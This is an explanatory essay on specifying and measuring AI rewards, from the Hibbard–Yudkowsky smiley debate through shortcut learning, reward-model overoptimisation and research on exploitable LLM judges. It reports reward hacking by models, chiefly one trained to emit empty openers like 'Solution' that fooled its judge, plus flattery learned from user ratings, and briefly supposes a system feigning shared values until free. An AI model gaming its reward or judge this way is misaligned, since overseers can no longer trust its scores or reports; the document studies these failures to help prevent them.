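4. A sufficiently powerful machine can make new things, including things that nobody could have put in the training set.
5. The machine's values are whatever the frozen classifier says they are. Its intelligence helps it to find things that score highly, but does nothing to correct the score.

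If the frozen concept includes molecular smiley faces, the machine has a reason to make as many as it can. Nobody would notice the fault early on, because a weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people. Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect concept of a human smile wouldn't be enough, since a powerful machine could force people's faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard answered in 2003 that intelligence requires a model of the world that predicts the long-term effects of actions, and that a mind with such a model would come to connect happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He compared this to a baby, whose simple responses to warmth and milk grow into love for its mother. He said that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

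This is a plausible account of how people develop, and it shows that simple rewards can lead to decent values in at least one kind of brain. But human babies also share many inherited mechanisms with their parents, so we can't infer from this example whether a machine that learns differently would develop decent values too.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that the smiley scenario is obviously contradictory because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley from a human face. He added that even simple neural networks can learn the difference.

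In the 2001 plan, simple machines first learn to recognise happiness, and engineers then build the resulting recogniser into a cleverer machine. The cleverer machine may be able to distinguish a smiley from a person while the older recogniser inside it still gives the smiley a high score. This isn't a contradiction, because different parts of the machine make the two judgements. Similarly, someone can know that a drink contains artificial sweetener and still enjoy the sweetness.

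Hibbard (2006) replied to this objection in *Two draft papers*, a public email to Yudkowsky. He argued that whoever can build a super-intelligence will also be able to build a recogniser more accurate than any human, so it was unfair to assume a poor implementation of his idea. That is a fair point, and the question then becomes what makes a recogniser accurate in situations that nobody has tested.

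### Telling things apart and sorting them

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, replied a week later that Hibbard was confusing two abilities. A computer can easily tell a picture of a smiley from a picture of a smiling person, because their pixels differ. Sorting new pictures into "happy" and "not happy" as the designer would is a different task, because the pictures alone don't determine the right category. *Magical Categories* uses the Mona Lisa to show that the right category depends on the purpose. Someone cataloguing paintings would say she is smiling, but someone building Hibbard's machine would not want it to count the painting as a happy person.

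To see the problem in a small example, suppose a camera records only three yes-or-no features: whether the object has an upturned mouth, whether it has living skin, and whether it looks large. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible images. A concept is a way of labelling each image "happy" or "not happy", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts.

The designers label five images. A smiling person close up is happy. A frowning person close up, a frowning person far away, a car close up and a car far away are not. Each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, which takes the number from 256 to 128, 64, 32, 16 and finally 8. All 8 agree about the five examples, but they disagree about the three images that nobody labelled:

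| Smiling person far away | Smiling statue close up | Tiny smiley | What the concept requires besides an upturned mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | Happy | Happy | Nothing |
| Happy | Not | Not | Living skin |
| Not | Happy | Not | Looking large |
| Not | Not | Not | Living skin and looking large |
| Happy | Happy | Not | Living skin or looking large |
| Happy | Not | Happy | Living skin or looking small |
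| Not | Happy | Happy | No living skin, or looking large |
| Not | Not | Happy | Living skin and looking large, or neither |

Half of the surviving concepts count the tiny smiley as happy. The designers wanted the system to learn the concept of an upturned mouth with living skin, but the simplest concept is an upturned mouth alone, and a learner that prefers simple rules would choose it.

The designers could rule that concept out with one more label, by showing the recogniser a smiling statue marked "not happy". Four concepts would remain, and two of them would still accept the tiny smiley. Hibbard was right that a network can learn to reject smileys, since anyone who thinks of smileys can put some in the training set, but Yudkowsky was worried about the borderline cases that nobody has thought of.

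The numbers for real pictures are vastly larger. A 256-by-256-pixel black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. The number of possible concepts is 2^(2^65,536). Labelling a million different images would reduce the exponent only to 2^65,536 − 1,000,000. Identifying one concept by elimination alone would require labelling every possible image.

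Besides eliminating concepts that don't fit its data, every practical learner starts with a preference for some concepts over others, called its *inductive bias*. *Magical Categories* concludes that learning from labelled examples depends almost entirely on this bias. The counting argument therefore proves that labels alone can't determine what a classifier has learned, but not that classifiers usually learn the wrong thing, since their bias might match ours well enough.

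Hibbard (2006) made his best reply to roughly this point in a second email, headed *Two draft papers*. He argued that people also learn from limited examples, and that they agree widely enough about what things are to understand one another. Almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley isn't a human being. In his view, a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify things as people do if agreement with people is what reinforces its learning.

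The condition at the end matters because it describes a recogniser that people keep correcting. By then Hibbard had already replaced hard-wired recognition with recognition that keeps learning. In 2012 he conceded that the 2001 column contained an error. In the small world, a recogniser that stops learning after five labels gets no information about what people think of the other three images, even if everyone agrees about them.

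In the same email exchange, Hibbard listed safeguards for a stronger version of his plan, such as counting the dead as maximally unhappy. In the example of the five people, the fifth person's death would then lower the average to 6.4, so the machine would no longer gain from it. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. That was too harsh on this point, since counting the dead this way does remove one bad incentive. But the safeguards all rely on the machine correctly recognising who is happy, which was the point in dispute.

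### Tanks, rulers and snow

Whether trained classifiers pick up the wrong concept is an empirical question. The best-known illustration is a story about tanks, which *Magical Categories* tells as a parable that "might or might not be fact". Yudkowsky had found several versions of it but no original source.

In the story, US Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees without tanks. They test it on another 100 photographs they had kept back, and it sorts them all correctly. The Pentagon then tries it on other pictures and finds that it does no better than chance. The researchers' photographs of tanks came from cloudy days and those without tanks from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing on the extra photographs didn't reveal this because they had the same flaw as the training set.

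*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) collects several better-documented cases of image classifiers that seem to have learned something other than their intended target. One that was supposed to find malignant skin lesions was more likely to classify an image as malignant if it contained a ruler. Another, meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays, may have learned to recognise the hospital where they were taken. Researchers deliberately trained a third on pictures of wolves in snow, and it seems to have detected snow. A classifier meant to detect criminality may have been separating smiling faces from frowning ones. If so, its designers had accidentally built something close to Hibbard's recogniser.

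Such a mistake is called *shortcut learning*. The classifier relies on a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why ordinary training encourages this. Once the network can classify most examples correctly from an easy cue, it learns nothing more from them and memorises the exceptions.

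Suppose, for example, that a caption gives the right answer for 950 of 1,000 training faces. With the usual training formula, each example pushes the network's output towards the right answer with a strength of 1 minus the probability the network assigns to that answer. At the start this strength is 0.5 per face, or 475 for the 950 faces together. Once the network has learned to use the captions and assigns the right answer a probability of 99%, the total falls to 9.5, so these faces do little more to train it to use mouths.

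Even a rare shortcut can mislead a detector. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) trained a program to detect approval in film reviews, using data in which certain actors' names went with one verdict, positive or negative. When 1% of the training data contained such a shortcut, the program misclassified every test review in which the actor's name pointed to the wrong verdict. Even a share of 0.1% had a significant effect. If a company trained a detector on customers' messages, a product name or popular phrase could easily appear that often.

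Sound classifiers can make the same mistake, which is relevant to the voices in Hibbard's plan. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained classifiers on sounds paired with a particular background. Performance fell when the background was missing for four pairs, including applause with laughter and birds with wind. It didn't fall for dogs with a clock, so a classifier doesn't always use a shortcut that is available in the data.

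### HappyFaces

Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduced HappyFaces, an image set that closely resembles Hibbard's example. Each image is a photograph of a face with a word written across it. In the labelled training images, the word is "HAPPY" on every smiling face and "SAD" on every face that isn't smiling. A standard classifier trained on these images may well classify by the word instead of the expression, because the word is more prominent.

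*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced an earlier method for problems in which a cue and the right answer always go together in the training data. It points out that a classifier that uses only the cue makes no training errors on such problems. Most methods for preventing shortcuts depend on a few counterexamples, so the researchers expected those methods to fail here.

HappyFaces therefore also provides unlabelled images, some of them mixed, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". The algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for words and one for expressions. A person then labels a single mixed image, and her answer shows which classifier she wanted.

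The task gets harder as the share of mixed images falls. Aligned AI reported that its own method was 92.5% accurate when 10% of the unlabelled images were mixed, and about 90% accurate on average over mix rates from 0% to 30%. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because mostly random behaviour can score 75%. For instance, if both classifiers read only the words, the word classifier would always be right and the expression classifier would be right half the time, which averages 75%.

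This is progress on the problem in the small world, because the algorithm detects that two concepts fit its examples and finds out which one people meant. But it needs mixed images to learn from, and it only has to separate two concepts. It could query people about molecular smileys only if they appeared among the unlabelled pictures, and a frozen recogniser can't query anyone after its release.

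Classifiers can also be wrong about images that look like nothing at all. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) took networks that were good at recognising objects or handwritten digits and searched for images that would get high scores from them. They found pictures that were meaningless to people but that the networks classified with 99.99% confidence, including one that looked like television static and was labelled a lion. Those networks are long out of date, but the result counters Hibbard's charge that Yudkowsky's scenario was absurd, because it shows that a classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can give nearly its highest possible score to something no person would confuse with a lion.

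### Do larger and newer models avoid shortcuts?

Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2006 that a neural network the size of a planet would have failed on the tank photographs in the same way. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) come close to testing this in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They compared 194 publicly available models that match images with text, the largest with more than 50 times as many parameters as the smallest.

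Their hardest test uses artificial pictures of cars. A model has to classify each car as a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup, while both the background and a nearby object may suggest the wrong answer. For example, a pickup might stand in a city street next to a traffic light. The researchers scored each model on the combination of car type, background and object on which it performed worst.

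Larger models did better on ordinary object recognition, with a correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. The correlation was 0.48 in a test with one misleading cue and 0.05, no better than chance, on the car pictures. Three models that all scored between 83% and 85% on ordinary recognition got 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% in their worst car category, a difference that their ordinary scores did not reveal.

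Better data helped more than bigger models. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% in their worst car category, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The models also differed in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. Yudkowsky was right that a bigger network doesn't solve the problem by itself, but Hibbard could reply that a competent builder would choose better examples.

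These models are small by current standards, but the confusion in HappyFaces hasn't disappeared. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, tested models that answer questions about pictures, including pictures with overlaid text denying the presence of a plainly visible object. Choosing a model by its confidence gave results more than 40 percentage points worse than the best model available. Their selection method, which measures how much each model relies on misleading cues, came within 3 points of the best. However, it needs 650 to 1,200 labelled examples from the setting where the model will be used, and nobody could supply those for a setting that a super-intelligent machine has yet to create.

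Other recent results are more encouraging. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that guiding image classifiers' training with language made them rely less on cues such as hair colour and more on faces. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two vision-language models on many kinds of misleading cue, and they got better at resisting kinds they had never seen. The models also got worse at questions without a misleading cue, so the researchers suspect they had partly learned a new shortcut.

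### Have language models solved the recognition problem?

Yudkowsky's examples involved recognisers that learn from labelled pictures. Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people describe, praise and condemn almost everything, and this text includes far more borderline cases than a photograph collection could contain. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this had changed the problem.

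Matthew Barnett separates two tasks: specifying a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does, and building an AI that pursues the outcomes the function scores highly. He argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was close to an adequate solution of the first task. If someone described an outcome and asked whether it was good, GPT-4 usually gave a sensible answer. Engineers could use these answers as a scoring function, which they couldn't do with a machine that understood human values but lied or kept silent about them.

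Barnett expected later models to do this for images as well as text. He concluded that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded under an earlier name, should now think alignment is easier than they once did.

The researchers reply that understanding was never the difficulty. Barnett quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who remembers his colleagues assuming that an advanced AI could read Wikipedia, observe some people and work out what they value. "The hard bit" was making it care. On this view, GPT-4's good answers are evidence of what it knows, but little evidence of what a more powerful system would try to do. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early.

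The older texts support each side on a different point. In 2006 Yudkowsky agreed that a super-intelligence could tell smileys from smiles, so he didn't think it would be ignorant of the difference. But *Magical Categories* also describes the real problem as one of communication, because no training data can fully convey the boundaries of a category such as "good". Barnett can reasonably say that this communication problem now looks easier than it did in 2008.

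It is also the part that matters most for a fixed detector. In Hibbard's plan the recogniser supplies the reward, so giving it a better concept of happiness directly improves what the machine learns from. Whether the machine's goals will come to match what the recogniser rewards is a separate problem, and Barnett says a good scoring function wouldn't solve it. He is fairly optimistic about that problem, though. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he accepts that GPT-4's apparent ethics could be fake, but finds it more plausible that good behaviour generalises to new situations as other learned abilities do.

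The two sides also disagree about how good the scoring function has to be. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2006 that people might want to change their own labels if they knew more or could think faster. *Magical Categories* adds that new technology creates cases where old examples don't help. Photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage, because nobody in ancient Greece faced that choice.

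Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement. A language model has also been trained on modern arguments about life support, so the Greek example is less worrying than it was. But a judge that is only as good as the owner would make the owner's mistakes, such as approving of a shiny worktop with a toxic film on it.

Events since 2023 complicate both positions. The GPT-4o of April 2025 would very probably have said, if asked, that flattery is not good advice, yet training based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had made it flatter people. This fits MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring, although the cause was an ordinary fault in the reward rather than a hidden aim.

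A year after his post, Barnett restated his main point that earlier theorists had expected AI systems to follow flawed goals literally, with disastrous results, whereas language models usually do what the user means. That is a good description of how they handle written instructions. But in training, the same model can still learn to exploit the exact wording of its reward, as happened with Composer's broken tool calls.

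Barnett's prediction about images had come only partly true by 2025, when general-purpose models still often failed to name the expected emotion in photographs of faces. Hibbard's plan requires this skill, and evidence about moral judgements in text doesn't show that models have it.

### How close is close enough?

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that a slightly wrong concept leads to a very bad result. Katja Grace doubts this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She points out that people's values already differ, and that the same person might reach different conclusions depending on how their thinking happened to go. Human values therefore cover a region rather than a single point, and a machine whose values fell within it might be no worse to have in charge than a stranger.

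Grace also questions the idea that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out one component could ruin the future. Without a dislike of boredom, for example, the ideal future might consist of one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that human faces could be called fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. She compares a person who omits boredom when writing down human values by hand to a child who omits the nose when drawing a face from memory. If machines learned her values as well as they learn faces, she thinks they might carry them out better than she does.

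Her comparison is a good reply to the claim that learned concepts must have large holes in them, but it is less reassuring about a machine that searches for the highest score. A face generator produces typical faces, similar to the ones it learned from, whereas Nguyen and colleagues searched for the images their classifier scored most highly and found images that looked like static. Grace answers that useful AI systems may not maximise so relentlessly. A system built from many learned habits could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to raise its score. She also allows for one case in which a small error in learning wouldn't stay small, where a system understands its situation and pretends to share people's values until it is free to act on its own.

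## What happens when a system searches for the highest score

The harm a slightly wrong detector does depends on how hard the system searches for high scores. The simplest search is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the system generates *n* answers and picks the one with the highest score. The policy and the detector stay the same, so *n* directly measures how hard the system is searching.

### Picking the best of n answers

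Suppose the quality of the answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The detector's score is the quality plus a random error, which follows the same kind of curve. An answer can score highly because it is good or because its error happens to be large, and the top answers usually have some of both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case. If the quality *X* and the error *Z* are independent and both follow bell curves, the average quality of answers with score *s* is

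E[*X* | *s*] = E[*X*] + (*s* − E[*X*] − E[*Z*]) × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

Here both averages are 0 and both variances are 1, so an answer's quality is on average half its score. Searching harder still improves the answers, but only by half as much as it raises the scores.

The outcome is very different if errors are rare but large. Suppose another detector is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000, but an odd phrase in the remaining one raises its score to 10 when its quality is −3.

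| *n* | Bell-curve error: score of the chosen answer | Bell-curve error: its quality | Rare large error: quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.71 |

On ordinary answers, the detector with rare errors is far more accurate, and up to *n* = 100 it also picks better answers. At *n* = 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer contains the odd phrase, and whenever one does, the detector picks an answer with that phrase. On average, the user would be better off with an answer chosen at random.

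### How a reward model learns from choices

A reward model, the usual detector for language models, is typically itself a language model whose text output engineers have replaced with a single number, the score. Its training data consist of pairs of answers and a record of which one a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a prediction of that choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)/*β*))

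Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores, and *β* sets how noisy people's choices are. With *β* = 1, A should win 73% of the time when it leads by 1 point and 95% of the time when it leads by 3.

Suppose the model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5, which the formula converts to a 43% chance that the person will choose A. If the person does choose A, training raises A's score and lowers B's, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to B, 0.57. These adjustments largely cancel out once the predictions match how often people choose each kind of answer.

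Only the difference between two scores affects the prediction, so adding 100 to every score would leave the prediction unchanged, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. The difference reflects how often people prefer A, not how much better A is. If 60% of people choose A, the difference settles at ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, whether A just had a nicer layout or B recommended a fatal drug dose that most annotators overlooked.

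### Quality rises, then falls

To measure what happens when a system optimises a reward model, researchers need to know the true quality of very many answers, and asking people is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers for a smaller reward model's score and checked the results with the gold model.

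They expressed the amount of optimisation as the *KL divergence* between the new policy and the starting one:

KL = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

*Q*(*x*) is the probability that the starting policy gives answer *x*, and *P*(*x*) is the new policy's probability. The divergence is measured in nats and is 0 if the two policies are the same. For best-of-*n* sampling it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.19 for *n* = 2, 1.4 for *n* = 10 and 5.9 for *n* = 1,000.

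With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gold score in best-of-n sampling followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*).

The coefficient *a* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *b* sets how soon the improvement reverses. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, for example, quality changes like this:

| *d* | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality relative to the starting policy | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0 |

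Quality peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5, and at *d* = 10 the system is no better than before anyone optimised it. The small detector's own score keeps rising roughly in proportion to *d*, so an engineer who looks only at that score sees steady progress. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), which also rises and then falls.

These coefficients are only an illustration. Reaching *d* = 5 by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion answers per request, and the experiment stopped at 60,000, or *d* ≈ 3.2. But Gao and colleagues did observe the rise and fall. They chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards.

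Larger detectors had a smaller *b*, so quality held up longer. More data also helped, although detectors trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but going over the same comparisons four times did not. A larger language model started out better and gained less from the optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. The more capable system therefore didn't exploit the detector sooner in this experiment, though the researchers compared only two sizes.

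Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the detector was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the detector may have learned to score longer answers higher without limit. This is the same kind of mistake as classifying faces by the word written across them. The mistake does no harm on ordinary answers, but a search for high scores leads to overlong answers that the detector scores too highly.

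The experiment uses a gold model in place of human judges, which probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice. People sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be right, and the experiment doesn't measure the further loss of quality this causes.

### How much searching the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a system should optimise given the amount of data behind its detector. They prove, for a simplified model in which answer quality follows a bell curve, that the average gain in quality is at most

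*σ* √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of quality, *K* the permitted divergence from the starting policy, *M* the number of comparisons, and *p* the share of possible answers relevant to a given request. With *σ* = 1, *p* = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7, so the gain can't exceed 4.17. Allowing the policy to diverge by more than 8.7 nats can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation. Doubling the data would raise the limit only to 4.33.

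They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and detectors of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons *M* grew from 600 to 300,000, the best quality that best-of-n sampling could reach rose almost exactly in line with √log *M*. For the smallest detector, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation, while a linear function of *M* explained 57.1%. Plain log *M* fit that detector almost as well, but fit the larger ones significantly worse. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the choices.

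Aouad and colleagues selected from ready-made answers rather than training a policy, and they used no human choices. If their result carries over to trained policies and human choices, a company can't solve the problem just by collecting more comparisons, because each doubling of the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of additional optimisation.

### Can a detector be impossible to exploit?

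In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when maximising a stand-in for the true reward is completely safe. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders:

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′),

where *J*(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. If no such policies exist, then improving the system's score can never make its true performance worse.

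Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A detector that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. A detector that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans each room or doesn't. Any plan that scores higher cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which makes up for a dirty kitchen.

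This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans anything else, while another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The detector scores them 0.6 and 0.5, but they are worth 0.6 and 1.5 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Their theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend on the current state and action. If the available policies include an open set, then two reward functions that are unhackable must rank all the policies identically, unless one of the functions gives every policy the same value. Roughly, including an open set means that the system can make any small change to some policy's action probabilities and still have an available policy. Restricting the system to policies that nearly maximise the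 score, or that act almost without randomness, doesn't help, because those sets also contain open sets.

The theorem does not apply to a finite list of policies. If the list includes at least two policies that behave differently, then for any true reward there is a useful stand-in that is unhackable even though it does not rank all the policies the same way. An engineer who lets a robot choose among twenty tested routines may therefore find a simpler detector that is safe, but to find it the engineer still needs to know how the owner would rank the routines.

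The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a detector hackable, even if training would never come across them. For example, a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change but scores badly on dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, which applies to detectors whose scores correlate with true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, and depends on whether that correlation survives optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a formal version, in which such a detector is hackable if the policy with the highest score has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

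If the reference robot cleans one room a day, the detector that ignores the kitchen passes this test, since the robot with the highest score cleans at least two rooms. The detector that gives 10 to an odd phrase fails, because the highest-scoring policy would always produce that phrase. This definition seems closer to what an engineer needs to know. But checking whether a detector meets it requires some idea of what the highest-scoring policy would do, which ordinary test data don't provide.

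### When a few errors are enormous

Engineers often try to prevent overoptimisation by keeping the policy close to its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can fail completely if the detector's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

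Suppose the starting policy's score exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*², so that one answer in a million scores above 1,000. Suppose a new policy scores above 1,000 on 1% of its answers and keeps the relative probabilities of its other answers the same. Its average score is higher by about 10 or more, but its divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.08 nats, which is less than the divergence from picking the better of two answers. If the threshold is a million instead, the policy can get a similar gain by giving such answers only once in 100,000, and the divergence falls to about 0.00015 nats.

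If those extreme scores are errors, the user gains nothing, because at least 99% of the answers are only as good as before and the rest score highly only because of the errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the score is heavy-tailed, for any target average score there is a policy that reaches it while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. Training won't necessarily find such a policy.

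Light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, are much less dangerous. If these errors are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy improves without limit as engineers relax the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. This matches the bell-curve column in the table of best-of-n results, where quality never fell.

Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models to look for heavy tails. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. They also ran an automated search for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03, so the catastrophic shortcut didn't exist in these models. But they don't think errors are independent of quality in practice, so their reassuring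 result for light-tailed errors, which assumes independence, may not apply to real detectors.

A detector with a maximum score can't have this problem. For instance, the household robot's combination of button and camera never gives more than 1.5. The robot can still overoptimise in the ordinary way, by repeating any behaviour that scores 1.5 for the wrong reason.

### Language models as judges of obedience

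A language model can check whether the robot did what its owner asked, which a button or a camera can't do. Engineers give the model an instruction and a response and ask whether the response complies. This is the closest thing today to an obedience detector, and engineers can use its output as a reward, as they can with other detectors.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a language model to answer questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge received the question, a correct reference answer and the model's response, and output yes or no. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, typically just "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge kept outputting yes.

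The researchers then tried ten such empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, on other judges. The table shows how often the judges accepted them on average across five sets of questions, and the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
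| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on ordinary responses, scoring 0.88 on 500 of them, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It would have passed an ordinary test, but the model being trained still learned to give the empty responses without anyone telling it to.

Some obvious remedies didn't work reliably. Asking Qwen2.5-72B to reason before each verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered its average error to 50.9%, but doing the same with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised its average error from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from Qwen2.5-72B, so that it only compared the response with the reference answer, cut its errors on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero, but on open-ended reasoning questions only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

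Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 machine-written solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled these "no", and added them to 160,000 existing examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted empty responses 0.1% of the time, although none of the ten test responses had been in the added data, and it agreed with people as well as before. This fixes one family of exploits already known to the researchers. They note that phrases typical of the end of a solution, such as signs of self-checking, still need study.

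These judges had a reference answer to compare with, but an instruction such as "write a polite reply in under 100 words and don't mention the price" has no single correct answer. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) covers such cases with 842 instructions, each broken into a checklist of requirements, about five on average. People marked which requirements each of 6,011 responses met. The researchers then had judges rank responses to the same instruction and compared these rankings with the human ones using Kendall's τ, on which a perfect ranking scores 1.

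Human judges scored 0.755, compared with 0.609 for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, and 0.525 for GPT-5.1. None of the specialised reward models exceeded 0.2. Models released since then may do better. The models' main weakness was failing to detect when a response broke a requirement, so an obedience detector of this kind would tend to produce false positives, which a search for high scores exploits.

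Judges also did worse when instructions contained more requirements and when the responses were better. The second result is a problem for training, because a system's responses become harder to judge as it learns to follow instructions. A frozen judge that was accurate enough at the start may not be accurate enough later in training.

### Length, layout and tone

A judge can also respond to features unrelated to the instruction. Findeis (2026) points out in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* that AI judges inherit many of the limitations of human judges and have additional ones, such as favouring their own answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve biases, including length bias, and found that even strong judges and reward models were highly susceptible to several of them.

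For example, four of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) chose answers formatted with markdown, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time. The human figure is rough because it comes from only two people, but the difference is large. A policy trained by the most extreme of these judges would soon add headings even to very short replies.

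Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026 as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two older ones. The 2026 judges hardly ever changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, a common bias in earlier models.

A full test for length bias has to add padding to each of two answers in turn. Earlier judges tended to favour long answers, so the usual test pads only the worse answer to see if the judge switches to it. Lukassen and colleagues point out that this test catches only judges that reward padding. A judge that penalises padding picks the wrong answer when the better one is padded.

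The same study tested eight *typed decision models*, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. They cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, which makes them attractive for scoring millions of answers. But when the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Good calibration, meaning that a model's probabilities matched how often it was right, did not protect against such biases.

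Correcting for a known bias doesn't necessarily stop overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Quality rose and then fell in the same way. Adding a correction for length changed the relationship between quality and divergence, but didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

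### Limiting the search

The usual way to keep a policy near its starting point is to subtract a penalty from the score, so that training maximises

average score − *λ* × KL,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that this brought no measurable improvement in true quality at a given divergence. It made the policy settle earlier on the same rising and falling curve, so it worked like stopping the training early. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

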